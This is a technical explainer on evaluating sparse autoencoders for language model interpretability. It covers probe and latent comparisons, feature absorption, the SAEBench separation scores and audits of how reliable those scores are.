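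The *SAE additivity residual* (SAR) is the share of the variance in the output that the best additive model can't explain. In the example with two latents, the four scores have a variance of 0.105. The best additive model misses each score by 0.05, for a mean squared error of 0.0025, so SAR is 0.0025 / 0.105, or about 0.024. SAR is this small even though the interaction supplies more than a fifth of the joint effect, so a small SAR doesn't rule out interactions that matter for a particular combination.

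The researchers tested six behaviours, including copying and subject–verb agreement, in Gemma 3 4B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. In many cases, the latents' individual effects explained most of the variation. Adding a term for each pair of latents improved the predictions for all 18 combinations of model and behaviour, and raised the average rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs from 0.978 to 0.996.

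A low SAR alone is weak evidence that the latents are the right parts. If the rest of the model responded linearly to every tested activation, SAR would be 0 for any set of vectors, even two that point in the same direction. Ma and colleagues therefore compared the latents with rotated versions that span the same subspace and have the same sum. The latents had a lower SAR in all 18 cases. For subject–verb agreement in Mistral, the median SAR was 0.022 for the latents and 0.120 for the rotations.

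This comparison is much more informative, but the rotated baseline has a weakness like that of isotropic directions in GPT-2. Removing a latent sets its strength to zero, while removing a rotated part can make a latent's strength negative. With three latents, for example, one rotated part can equal two-thirds of the second latent's contribution, plus two-thirds of the third's, minus one-third of the first's. Keeping only that part gives the first latent a negative strength, which most autoencoders never produce. Some of the extra interaction may therefore come from activations that the model doesn't normally encounter.

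An interaction also doesn't prove that two features share a direction. A later layer may respond only when both features are present, as it should if one represents "not" and the other "good". Perpendicular directions tighten Miller and colleagues' bound on unintended effects, but they can still interact in this way.

Summing the directions' individual effects predicted their combined effect much less accurately when the researchers added directions than when they removed existing contributions. They steered Llama 3.1 8B with combinations of 16 published directions and measured the effect on 1,400 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Individual effects explained about 36% of the variation between combinations, and including interactions between pairs raised this to 61%.

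## Comparing probe directions with sparse autoencoder features

A probe learns a concept from labels, while a sparse autoencoder learns its latents without any. If both methods find the same direction, that direction is less likely to be an artifact of either one. Their directions often differ, and how they differ helps narrow down the cause.

### Three comparisons

A tester who has a labelled concept, a probe for it and an autoencoder for the same layer can make three comparisons:

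1. Compute the cosine similarity between the probe's weights and each latent's direction, and note the closest latents.
2. Record which inputs activate those latents, and compare them with the labels.
3. Train a classifier that can use only k latents, and compare it with the full probe as k increases.

For the first comparison, the tester must choose between a latent's encoder and decoder directions. The encoder direction is the natural counterpart of a probe's weights, because both are used to read from the representation. The decoder direction can be used to measure the latent's effect on the probe, because its dot product with the probe's weights is how much the probe's score rises when the latent's strength rises by one.

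The tester needs to compare the cosine between a probe direction and a feature with the cosine expected by chance. Activations in Gemma 2 2B have 2,304 dimensions, so two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in absolute value. Among 16,384 random directions, the one closest to a given probe direction would have a cosine of about 0.08, so a best match of that size is not evidence that the probe and the autoencoder agree.

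The second comparison uses *precision*, the share of a latent's firings that fall on texts with the concept, and *recall*, the share of texts with the concept on which the latent fires. The *F1 score* combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) uses precision and recall to judge how broad a unit is. High precision with low recall suggests that the unit responds to something narrower than the concept, such as French nouns instead of French. Low precision with high recall suggests that it responds to something broader, or to a mixture of unrelated features.

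The third comparison is *k-sparse probing*, which Gurnee and colleagues applied to neurons in language models. The tester chooses k latents and trains a new logistic regression on those alone. Trying every set of k latents would take too long, so researchers use shortcuts to choose them. The simplest is to rank each latent by the difference between its average strength on texts with and without the concept, then keep the top k. Another is to train a probe on all the latents with a lasso penalty, then keep the k latents with the largest weights.

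### A worked example

Suppose a network stores French along the horizontal axis and formality along the vertical axis. Formal French texts have the activation (1, 1), informal French texts (1, −1), formal texts in other languages (−1, 1), and informal texts in other languages (−1, −1). A probe for French finds the direction (1, 0).

An autoencoder with four latents could use one each for French, not French, formal and informal, so that every text activates two latents. It could also use one for each of the four combinations, so that every text activates only one. Both dictionaries reconstruct the activations perfectly, but the training objective favors the second because it is sparser. In the second dictionary, the latents for informal and formal French have directions (0.71, −0.71) and (0.71, 0.71). Each has a cosine of 0.71 with the French probe, and no latent has the probe's direction,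 even though the network stores French along its own direction.

Now suppose the latents fire slightly imperfectly on a test set of 60 informal French, 40 formal French and 100 other texts:

| Classifier | French texts found | False alarms | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informal French latent (k = 1) | 60 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Both French latents (k = 2) | 96 | 2 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
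| Five latents (k = 5) | 97 | 2 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Full probe | 98 | 2 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The large jump from k = 1 to k = 2, followed by almost no further gain, suggests that two latents together encode the concept. If k = 1 had matched the full probe, one latent would have been enough. If a large gap had remained at k = 5, the information might be spread over many latents or lie in the part of the activation that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct.

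The ranking method can hide the jump in F1. Suppose a third latent fires on 55 of the same 60 informal French texts, and all latents fire at strength 1. The difference in average strength is 0.60 for the first latent, 0.55 for its near-copy and 0.34 for the formal French latent. Ranking by this difference selects the two informal latents at k = 2, so F1 stays at 0.75. The lasso penalty makes this less likely because it tends to discard near-copies.

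### When both methods follow the wrong cue

A probe learns whatever separates its positive training examples from its negative ones. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a probe for politicians, which may detect political content in general if the negative examples are names of people who aren't politicians, or people in general if the negative examples are random words.

This could make a probe disagree with a latent that does represent politicians. But a misleading cue can also make the two methods agree. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, examined a dataset for telling ChatGPT's writing from human writing. One latent separated the two with an AUROC of 0.82, but it fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The machine-written texts more often ended in a full stop, and the human ones in a space. An ordinary probe had learned the same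 shortcut, and its highest scores on 2.8 million tokens of other text were for punctuation.

### Splitting and absorption

The two French latents are an example of *feature splitting*, in which several narrower latents divide up a concept. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a real case in an autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B, where one latent fired on tokens beginning with a capital L and another on tokens beginning with a lowercase l. They count a split whenever adding one more latent to a k-sparse probe raises F1 by more than 0.03. This kind of splitting does little harm, because a tester can find the latents and describe each one.

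*Feature absorption*, in which a narrow latent fires in place of a broader one, is harder to notice because the broad latent may fail to fire in only a few cases. Chanin and colleagues studied it using the task of naming a word's first letter, for which the labels are certain. Each prompt contained a few solved examples and then a new word, and they recorded the activation at that word. They trained a probe for each of the 26 letters and matched it to the latent with the closest encoder direction. The autoencoders came from Gemma Scope, a public collection for the Gemma 2 models.

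No autoencoder's latents matched the probes' average F1 score. Letter latents tended to have high precision and low recall in autoencoders with few active latents per token, and the reverse in those with many.

One latent in layer 3 looked like a detector for words that start with S and had an F1 score of 0.81. It fired on most of these words but not on "short", although the probe classified "short" correctly and the model could spell it. A second latent, which responds to variants of "short", fired instead. Its decoder direction had a cosine of 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of the first latent's. But it fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount along the probe's direction.

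Two ablations showed that the model used this contribution. Removing the "short" latent sharply lowered the model's score for S relative to the other letters, but removing only the part of the latent orthogonal to the probe's direction had no significant effect.

### Why training favours absorption

Every "short" token also starts with S, so the two features form a hierarchy. Suppose they have perpendicular unit directions s and t, and the activation for "short" is s + t. With one latent for each feature, both fire at strength 1, for a total of 2. The autoencoder can instead give the "short" latent the direction of s + t and leave the S latent inactive on this word. One latent then fires at strength 1.41 and reconstructs the activation equally well. This is sparser by both common measures, the number of active latents and the sum of their strengths.

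Chanin and colleagues prove a version of this argument in which the length of the decoder directions isn't fixed and the total falls from 2 to 1. They also trained small autoencoders on four perpendicular features. When the features occurred independently, each latent recovered one feature perfectly. When one feature occurred only together with another, the autoencoder absorbed the more common feature into the rarer one's latent. When the rarer feature appeared alone 5% of the time, absorption was partial, and the more common feature's latent fired at 0.67 instead of 1 when both features were present.

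Absorption occurred with only four feature directions in a 50-dimensional space, so it doesn't require superposition. Even when a network stores two concepts in perpendicular directions, an autoencoder can learn latents that mix them.

### Detecting absorption by ablation

The original detector looks for cases like "short" in four steps:

1. Use k-sparse probing to find a letter's main latents, including any splits.
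2. Collect the words that the full probe classifies correctly but on which none of these latents fires.
3. For each word, estimate how much removing each active latent would lower the score of the correct letter, compared with the average score of the other letters.
4. Count the word as a case of absorption if the latent with the largest effect leads the next one by at least 1.0 and has a cosine above 0.025 with the probe.

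The absorption rate is the number of such cases divided by the number of words with the letter that the probe classifies correctly. The cosine threshold is close to chance and only discards latents that clearly don't match, so the evidence comes mainly from the ablation.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including some for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. In Gemma 2 2B, the absorption rate was higher in autoencoders with more latents and in those with fewer active latents per token. *SAEBench*, a set of tests by Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), also reports more absorption in larger dictionaries for seven autoencoder designs, though the increase was minor for Matryoshka autoencoders. These results are consistent with the lower feature sensitivity that Tian and colleagues measured in larger dictionaries, but they don't prove that absorption caused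 the lower sensitivity.

The detector probably undercounts because it misses cases where several latents share the missing information or the main latent fires weakly. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B. By then, attention has copied the letter to the end of the prompt, so removing a latent at the word itself hardly affects the answer.

### Why the detectors can disagree

Chanin and colleagues also describe a detector that needs no ablation. It measures how much of the activation's component along the probe's direction comes from each latent:

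**share = (latent's strength × decoder direction · probe direction) / (activation · probe direction)**

If the activation for "short" has a component of 5 along the probe's direction, a latent with strength 30 and a cosine of 0.12 with that direction contributes 3.6, or 72%. A large share from a latent outside the main ones indicates absorption. This test is faster, works at every layer, and can cover cases where several latents absorb the feature or the main latent still fires weakly. Karvonen and colleagues likewise extended the original measure to all layers and to partial and shared absorption.

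The projection detector measures what the latents contribute to a direction, while the ablation detector measures what a particular answer depends on. If the probe's direction partly follows a correlated cue, the projection detector also counts contributions to that cue. If the model stores the information elsewhere too, or doesn't use it for the answer, the ablation detector finds nothing.

Jakub Dvořák's blog post *Does the standard SAE feature-absorption metric over-report?* compares the projection and ablation detectors on whether a token starts with a capital letter. The projection detector flagged a single dominant substitute on 12% of 130 tokens, compared with 3% for random directions. The ablation detector flagged none of 727 tokens in Gemma 2 2B and none of 273 in Gemma 2 9B. Gemma 2 9B answered the capitalization question with 91% accuracy, so inability to do the task doesn't explain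 why the detector flagged none of its tokens. At the same layer, the ablation detector found absorption for spelling at a rate of 4.5%.

Dvořák suggests that the autoencoder spreads capitalization over several latents, so no single one matters causally. The evidence is thin because it covers only one property and one model family, and the confidence intervals for 12% and 3% overlap slightly. The post also reports a weakness in the ablation detector, whose measured absorption rate depends partly on how well the model does the task, even when the dictionary stays the same. As the model's accuracy on first letters rose from 53% to 97%, that rate rose from 1.1% to 3.0%, while the projection rate stayed near 60%.

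### Do latents make better probes?

If latents correspond to the concepts a model uses, a classifier built from a few of them should have an advantage when data are scarce or unreliable, because it has far fewer irrelevant directions to fit. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 yes/no datasets covering topics from grammar to front-page headlines. Their main results use activations at the last token of each text in Gemma 2 9B.

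The latent-based probes used logistic regression on 16 or 128 latents. The five baselines used the activations directly: logistic regression, regression on principal components (the directions of greatest variance), nearest neighbours, decision trees and small neural networks. The researchers chose the best method on validation data, as a practitioner would, to avoid selecting methods by their test results. They then checked whether adding the latent-based probes to the available methods improved the test results.

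| Condition | What varied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Up to 1,024 balanced training examples | Slightly worse with latents |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No meaningful improvement |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples | No meaningful improvement |
| Wrong labels | 0% to 50% of training labels flipped | No meaningful improvement |
| Changed inputs | Eight datasets with new languages, names or harder examples | Latents often worse |

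In the last two conditions the validation data would have been misleading, so the researchers compared one latent-based probe directly with logistic regression.

A latent can score well on a test and still represent something narrower than the concept it appears to match. A latent for "living room" detected the phrase in English with an AUROC of 0.99, but its AUROC fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the test texts into French, because it didn't activate on the French phrase at all. No test on English text could have revealed this limitation.

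The strength of the baseline also mattered. Latent-based probes beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets when they read only the last token. When they could take each latent's highest value over the whole text, they beat last-token baselines on 19.6% of datasets, but this fell to 8.7% once the baselines could also combine information across tokens.

Latents did better in one case. Many sentences in a standard grammar dataset appear to be mislabelled, based on a majority vote of three language models. On those sentences, a single latent for ungrammatical text agreed with the vote much more often than logistic regression did. A latent learns without labels, so it can't learn their errors. But the two classifiers had about the same accuracy over all sentences, so the latent must have done worse on the correctly labelled ones.

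Kantamneni and colleagues note that even a dictionary of a model's true features might help probes only a little. Their result is therefore evidence against latents as a practical tool for classification, but not strong evidence that they are the wrong units.

### Different dictionary sizes give different units

The best match for a probe also depends on the size of the dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether autoencoders converge on a unique and complete set of indivisible units. They compared eight dictionaries, with 768 to 98,304 latents, for the same layer of GPT-2 small, and two for Gemma 2 2B.

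Their first method, *stitching*, inserts a latent from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the latent carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it gets worse, the smaller dictionary already covered that information, and the reconstruction includes it twice. Latents whose decoder directions had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every direction in the smaller dictionary tended to improve the reconstruction. Of the 1,536 latents in one dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the dictionary of 768, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure". Smaller dictionaries are therefore incomplete, and a probe may have no matching latent only because the dictionary is too small to include the concept.

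Larger dictionaries have the opposite problem, because they can assign a single latent to a combination of features. With one latent for each of three colours and three shapes, a dictionary uses six latents, and every coloured shape activates two. A larger dictionary can instead use nine latents, one for each combination, such as "blue square", so that every coloured shape activates only one. The four combined latents for French and formality arise in the same way.

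Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second autoencoder on the decoder directions of the first. This *meta-SAE* had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to rebuild each of 49,152 directions. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into parts for science, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E, among others. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also resembled the latents of a small autoencoder trained directly on GPT-2's activations.

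The breakdown is incomplete, since the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. The meta-SAE also has its own dictionary size, so there is no more reason to treat its parts as the final units than to treat the original latents that way. Still, the breakdown shows that many latents in a large dictionary share components. A tester who finds no latent near a probe's direction should therefore repeat the comparison with dictionaries of other sizes before concluding that the concept has no direction.

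### What a match or mismatch implies for separation

| Result | What it supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The full probe is accurate, but no latent is close to it | The concept is linearly readable | Whether it has its own direction, or the dictionary splits or omits it |
| A few latents together match the probe | The dictionary divides the concept | Whether the network divides it in the same way |
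| A broad latent misses cases that the probe gets right | Absorption, or a latent narrower than the concept | Which latents supply the missing information |
| One latent matches both the probe and the labels | The dictionary has a useful entry for the concept | Whether both follow a shortcut, and whether the model uses the latent |

An accurate probe is weak evidence of separation because many directions can support the same reading, as they did for gender in BERT.

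A match between a latent and the labels also needs a baseline, because searching thousands of latents will turn up some good matches by luck. Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 result by Korznikov and co-authors, in which autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. Running the same k-sparse probes on such an autoencoder would show how much of a match comes from training.

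Firing patterns also show only what a latent responds to, not its effect on the output. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) compared each encoder direction with the model's input tokens and each decoder direction with its output tokens, without using any text. They looked for latents whose closest tokens formed a coherent group. In Llama 3.1 8B, many latents in early layers had a coherent group on the input side, but almost none had one on the output side. The last layers showed the reverse. A latent can therefore have a clear meaning as a detector without directly promoting any related word.

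Liu and Deng then removed latents that had a coherent output group. In 88% to 100% of comparisons, depending on the model and layer, this changed the score of the latent's top token more than removing a latent without such a group did. The test favours these latents because they were chosen for decoder directions that line up with output tokens. The equivalent test for a latent that matches a probe for French would be to remove it and check whether the model becomes less likely to continue a French text in French.

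## Scoring how well a sparse autoencoder separates concepts

Removing one latent and checking the output tests only one entry in a dictionary. Researchers who design sparse autoencoders need to compare whole dictionaries, and SAEBench, a set of tests by Karvonen and colleagues, has become the standard way to do this. Three of its eight scores measure how well a dictionary separates labelled concepts. The tester changes the latents tied to one concept and checks whether other concepts stay the same.

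### RAVEL

Jing Huang and co-authors introduced RAVEL (Resolving Attribute–Value Entanglements in Language Models) in 2024. The aim is to change one attribute of an entity without changing the others. For example, the model should place Paris in Japan but still answer that people in Paris speak French. Karvonen and colleagues adapted the test to autoencoders:

1. Choose cities or Nobel Prize winners that the model knows well. The attributes are country, continent and language for cities, and country of birth, field and gender for prize winners.
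2. Run the model on prompts about Paris and Tokyo, and encode the activation at the last token of each name.
3. Copy the values of selected latents from Tokyo to Paris. Decode the result and put it in place of the model's activation for Paris.
4. Let the model complete the prompts about Paris.

*Cause* measures how often the target attribute changes as intended. *Isolation* measures how often the other attributes stay the same. The final score is their average:

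**RAVEL = (cause + isolation) / 2**

An edit that changed nothing would score 0 for cause and 1 for isolation, so its overall score would still be 0.5. Karvonen and colleagues trained a rotation of the representation space for this task as a practical ceiling, and it scored 0.87. The useful range is therefore narrow, mostly between 0.5 and 0.87.

To select the latents in step 3, the researchers train a mask that includes or excludes each one. Half of the 7,000 training examples reward changing the target attribute, and the other half reward preserving the other attributes. They compute the score on 3,000 other examples. The score measures the best set of latents this training can find, which may contain more latents than a person could inspect.

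Step 3 also discards the part of the activation that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, so poor reconstruction can lower a RAVEL score even if the latents separate the attributes well. Karvonen and colleagues tried adding that part back, but this often lowered the score by about 0.02.

### Targeted probe perturbation

RAVEL requires a model that can answer questions about hundreds of entities. *Targeted probe perturbation* (TPP) requires only labelled texts, stored activations and the autoencoder. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, introduced it as a measure of how well an autoencoder separates similar concepts. Each text must belong to exactly one class, such as a profession:

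1. Train a linear probe for each class on the model's activations, and record its accuracy.
2. For each class, select the N latents that contribute most to its probe's score.
3. Set those latents to zero and leave the rest of the activation unchanged, including the part that the autoencoder doesn't reconstruct.
4. Measure the accuracy of every probe again, without retraining any of them.

**TPP = average drop in accuracy for the targeted class's probe − average drop for the other probes**

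The formula printed in the SAEBench paper has the opposite sign, but the scores it reports are positive for working autoencoders. Here is an invented example with three professions:

| Latents removed | Accountant probe | Dentist probe | Filmmaker probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 96% | 94% |
| Accountant latents | 65% | 94% | 93% |
| Dentist latents | 94% | 60% | 94% |
| Filmmaker latents | 88% | 95% | 70% |

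The probes lose 30, 36 and 24 percentage points when the tester removes their own latents, an average of 30. When the tester removes another concept's latents, the six drops are 2, 1, 1, 0, 7 and 1 points, an average of 2. TPP is therefore 0.30 − 0.02 = 0.28. This average does not show the worst case, in which the accountant probe loses 7 points when the tester removes the filmmaker latents.

A low TPP has two possible causes. The selected latents may carry several professions, so all the probes lose accuracy together, or each profession may be spread over more than N latents, so no probe loses much accuracy. Only the first is a failure of separation, and distinguishing the two causes requires reporting the two averages separately.

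A high TPP also doesn't rule out that other latents still carry the profession. TPP keeps the old probes, so a large drop shows only that the removed latents supplied what this probe was using. When Naowarat and colleagues trained new probes after removing a subspace, they often found that the concept was still readable.

### Spurious correlation removal

The classes in TPP exclude each other, so it can't test whether an autoencoder separates concepts that occur together, such as gender and profession. *Spurious correlation removal* (SCR) does this with a classifier that has learned an unwanted cue. It builds on SHIFT, a method by Samuel Marks and co-authors in which a person inspects the latents behind a classifier and switches off the irrelevant ones. SCR automates the choice:

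1. Collect biographies of male professors and female nurses only. Train a linear classifier to distinguish professors from nurses. It can succeed by using profession, gender or both.
2. Train a separate probe for gender, and select the N latents that contribute most to it.
3. Set those latents to zero.
4. Test the original classifier on a balanced set that also includes female professors and male nurses.

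**SCR = (accuracy after removal − accuracy before) / (accuracy of an unbiased classifier − accuracy before)**

Suppose the biased classifier is right on 65% of the balanced set, and a classifier trained directly on profession is right on 95%. If removing the gender latents raises the biased classifier to 80%, SCR is (80 − 65)/(95 − 65) = 0.5. If the removed latents also encode profession, accuracy can fall below 65%, which makes SCR negative.

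SAEBench averages SCR over four pairs of professions, with gender as the cue, and four pairs of Amazon product categories, with review sentiment as the cue. This is a small set of concepts. Both SCR and TPP also depend on N. Karvonen and colleagues computed both scores for several values of N up to 500 and based their main results on N = 20, which is few enough for a person to inspect.

### Automated interpretability scoring

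SAEBench also uses a language model to estimate how well people could understand single latents. GPT-4o mini reads texts that activate a latent, with the activating tokens marked, and writes a description. It then receives the description and 14 unlabelled texts and predicts which ones activate the latent. Two of the texts are among those that activate the latent most strongly, two come from a sample weighted towards stronger activations, and ten are random. The score is the share of correct predictions, averaged over 1,000 latents.

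Most latents are inactive on most random texts, so a judge that always answered "no" would be right on about 10 of 14 texts, or 71%. That baseline makes a score of 0.84 much less impressive.

The interpretability score also doesn't test whether concepts are separated. A latent for "blue square" is easy to describe, although it combines two concepts. In SAEBench, larger dictionaries generally had higher interpretability scores despite more feature absorption.

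Results from different papers are hard to compare because each pipeline involves many choices. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues varied those choices for four kinds of interpretability score and two language models. They concluded that the scores don't reliably reflect stable properties of the latents. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* adapts existing methods so that they don't need a written description of each latent, which keeps a poor description from being mistaken for a poor latent.

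### The Matryoshka result

Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 autoencoders of seven designs: the original ReLU design, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Gated, P-anneal and Matryoshka. Each autoencoder had roughly 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents, and they aimed for six levels of sparsity, from 20 to 640 active latents per token. They trained the autoencoders on activations from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 8 of Pythia-160M, using the same training data in the same order.

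The remaining four scores cover reconstruction, k-sparse probing, absorption and *unlearning*. Unlearning tests whether suppressing latents can remove knowledge of dangerous biology without harming other knowledge. Reconstruction is the most common basis for comparing designs. SAEBench measures it by how well the model still predicts text when the autoencoder's output replaces the real activation.

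Matryoshka autoencoders looked best at separating concepts, but a researcher who chose a design by reconstruction alone would have rejected them. They reconstructed slightly worse than TopK and BatchTopK autoencoders at the same sparsity. But with 65,000 latents and 40 to 200 of them active, they had the best results on RAVEL, TPP, SCR and absorption, and the best or nearly the best on k-sparse probing. Karvonen and colleagues put the margins on SCR and absorption at 30–40%.

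The Matryoshka design's advantage also grew with dictionary size, as its SCR generally rose while that of most other designs fell. The researchers suggest that ordinary large dictionaries split broad concepts into fragments. A Matryoshka autoencoder must also reconstruct activations with its smaller inner dictionaries, which favors broad latents.

The result has limits even if all the scores are sound. Above 200 active latents, Matryoshka was often no better than the other designs, and its advantage on SCR didn't appear in Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues attribute the missing SCR advantage to the small model's weaker representations of professions and similar concepts.

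### How much a score changes when nothing else does

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), SAEBench co-author David Chanin audited six of the benchmark's evaluations: RAVEL, TPP, SCR, automated interpretability and two versions of k-sparse probing. The original version of k-sparse probing uses five datasets, and the newer one uses the 113 that Kantamneni and colleagues collected.

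Each evaluation involves random choices, such as which texts to sample and how to initialize a probe. Chanin ran each evaluation five times on the same public autoencoder, which has about 65,000 latents and was trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Only the random seed changed between runs, so any variation in the results is noise.

| Score | Mean | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
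|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL, combined | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, cause only | 0.676 | 0.019 | 0.075 |
| k-sparse probing, 113 datasets (k = 5) | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| k-sparse probing, 5 datasets (k = 1) | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents removed | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
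| TPP, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |
| TPP, 500 latents removed | 0.345 | 0.010 | 0.039 |

The last column shows how far apart two autoencoders' scores must be for a researcher who scores each autoencoder once to conclude that they differ. Let σ be the standard deviation of a score across seeds. If the autoencoders are equally good, the difference between their scores has a variance of σ² + σ² = 2σ², so its standard deviation is √2 × σ. If σ were known, 95% of differences would lie within 1.96 × √2 × σ, or 2.77σ, of zero.

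However, σ is unknown, and the standard deviation s of five runs is only a rough estimate of it. Chanin therefore replaces 1.96 with 2.78, the corresponding value of Student's t-distribution with four degrees of freedom:

**smallest reliable difference = 2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93 s**

For TPP with 50 latents removed, two autoencoders' scores must differ by more than 3.93 × 0.021, or about 0.083, to be distinguishable. The first autoencoder scores only 0.094, so a second would have to score below 0.011 or above 0.177.

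Averaging several runs reduces the difference in scores needed to tell two autoencoders apart. With n runs per autoencoder, the formula becomes t × √(2/n) × s, where t has 2n − 2 degrees of freedom. This gives about 2.3 s for three runs and 1.5 s for five. The audit's appendix gives 1.6 s and 1.0 s, which don't follow from its own formula. Even with five runs each, two autoencoders must differ by about 0.03 on TPP with 50 latents removed, which is a third of the score itself.

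RAVEL's combined score varies much less between runs than its two parts, cause and isolation. Cause has a standard deviation of 0.019 and isolation 0.018. If they varied independently, their average would have a standard deviation of about 0.013. The combined score's actual standard deviation is 0.001, so runs with higher cause scores must have isolation scores that are lower by almost the same amount. The trained mask apparently strikes a different balance between them in each run. A difference of 0.004 in the combined score is therefore meaningful, but a researcher can't tell from one run whether it came from stronger edits or fewer side effects.

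These thresholds are approximate because the noise differed by up to about a factor of two among the four public autoencoders Chanin tested, which came from three model families. More importantly, the thresholds cover only repeated scoring of the same autoencoder, not how much a score would change if someone trained the same design again.

### Telling similar designs apart

To measure the variation between training runs, Chanin trained four versions of a Matryoshka autoencoder three times each. The versions differed only in how many inner dictionaries the training sampled at each step. For each score, Chanin compared the variance between versions with the variance between training runs and the variance between snapshots of one run. The share due to the version was:

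| Score | Share of variance due to the version |
|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 0.39 |
| k-sparse probing, 113 datasets (k = 1) | 0.27 |
| RAVEL, combined | 0.25 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.16 |
| TPP, 10 latents removed | 0.10 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.09 |
| RAVEL, cause only | 0.02 |

In simulations with pure noise, the share exceeded 0.20 less than once in 1,000 trials and exceeded 0.10 about 2% of the time. Only 7 of the 34 scores and settings passed 0.20, and four of those measured reconstruction or how many latents were in use. The order of the shares is still informative, but their values are imprecise because each version had three runs and gradual improvement during training counts as noise between snapshots.

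For SCR and TPP with 10 latents removed, each of the three training runs had a different winner among the four versions. By itself, this is weak evidence against the metrics, because picking a winner at random for each run would also produce three different ones 38% of the time.

The scores also agreed less when the autoencoders were more alike. The rank correlation between pairs of scores averaged 0.44 across four clearly different autoencoders, but only 0.08 across the four Matryoshka versions. For the five-dataset version of k-sparse probing, the correlation between scores at k = 1 and k = 10 was −0.4. Large differences between designs tend to show up in most scores, but a small improvement in one score is a poor predictor of changes in the others.

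### Scores that fall during training

The four clearly different autoencoders were two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka autoencoders, with 50 or 100 active latents. Chanin trained each on 1.5 billion tokens and scored it repeatedly during training. The scores for reconstruction, both versions of k-sparse probing, automated interpretability and combined RAVEL all improved over time.

Whether TPP rose or fell as the number of tokens increased depended on how many latents the test removed. It rose in all four autoencoders with 2, 5 or 10 latents removed, and fell in all four with 50 or more. With 500 removed, it fell by between 0.026 and 0.062 per billion tokens. SCR also fell in all four with 50 or more latents removed. With 10 removed, it fell in both BatchTopK autoencoders, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens, but not in the Matryoshka ones.

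Chanin treats a falling score as a clear sign that something other than quality determines it. That conclusion assumes that training improves every aspect of quality, but separation may be an exception. Because the training objective favors absorption, a BatchTopK autoencoder trained for longer could reconstruct better and separate worse, and the drop in SCR would then be accurate. The difference between BatchTopK and Matryoshka is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it. Settling the question requires autoencoders whose quality is known.

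### Testing the scores on known features

No one knows the true features of a language model, so *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) generates artificial activations from features that are known by construction. Carbonneau and colleagues also used artificial codes with known answers to test factor-based scores, but *SynthSAEBench* works at the scale of a real dictionary.

The standard version has 16,384 features, each with a random unit direction. Activations follow the additive model exactly, with a constant vector as the remainder. The generator also copies several complications of real data:

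- **Hierarchy.** The generator arranges 10,880 features in 128 trees. Each feature above the lowest level has four children, which can be active only when their parent is. Two children of the same parent are never active together.
- **Unequal frequency.** A few features are common and most are rare.
- **Varying strength.** An active feature's strength changes from one input to the next.
- **Superposition.** The features outnumber the dimensions.

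Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe the benchmark as a lower bound. If a design can't recover features on it, where the linear representation hypothesis is true by construction, it is unlikely to recover them in a real model.

Two scores measure how well the latents recover the true features. The *mean correlation coefficient* pairs each latent with a different true feature, choosing the pairing that maximizes the total absolute cosine between their directions, and averages those cosines. The second score pairs each latent with the feature whose activity it follows most closely and computes the F1 score of the latent's firing as a detector of that feature. A latent can do well on the first score and badly on the second if its direction is exactly right but it fires on all the correct inputs and an equal number of wrong ones, which gives a cosine of 1 but a precision of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67.

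Chanin trained 35 autoencoders on these activations, covering five designs at seven levels of sparsity. Each had 4,096 latents, enough for a quarter of the features. Chanin assumes that each autoencoder learns roughly the 4,096 most common features. The rest serve as a control, because a good score should not depend on features for which the autoencoder has no latents.

The audit then recreated the tests with these features in place of professions and genders. TPP used groups of four children of the same parent. SCR used pairs of features from different trees, which can occur together. For k-sparse probing, some tasks asked whether a single feature was active and others asked about combinations, such as one feature together with another. The table shows how closely each score's ranking of the 35 autoencoders matched the rankings by true recovery:

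| Score | Latents used or removed | Rank correlation with recovered directions | Rank correlation with recovered firing |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-sparse probing, single features | 16 | 0.49 | −0.22 |
| k-sparse probing, combinations partly outside the dictionary | 16 | 0.82 | 0.46 |
| TPP, features in the dictionary | 10 | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| | 500 | 0.60 | −0.49 |
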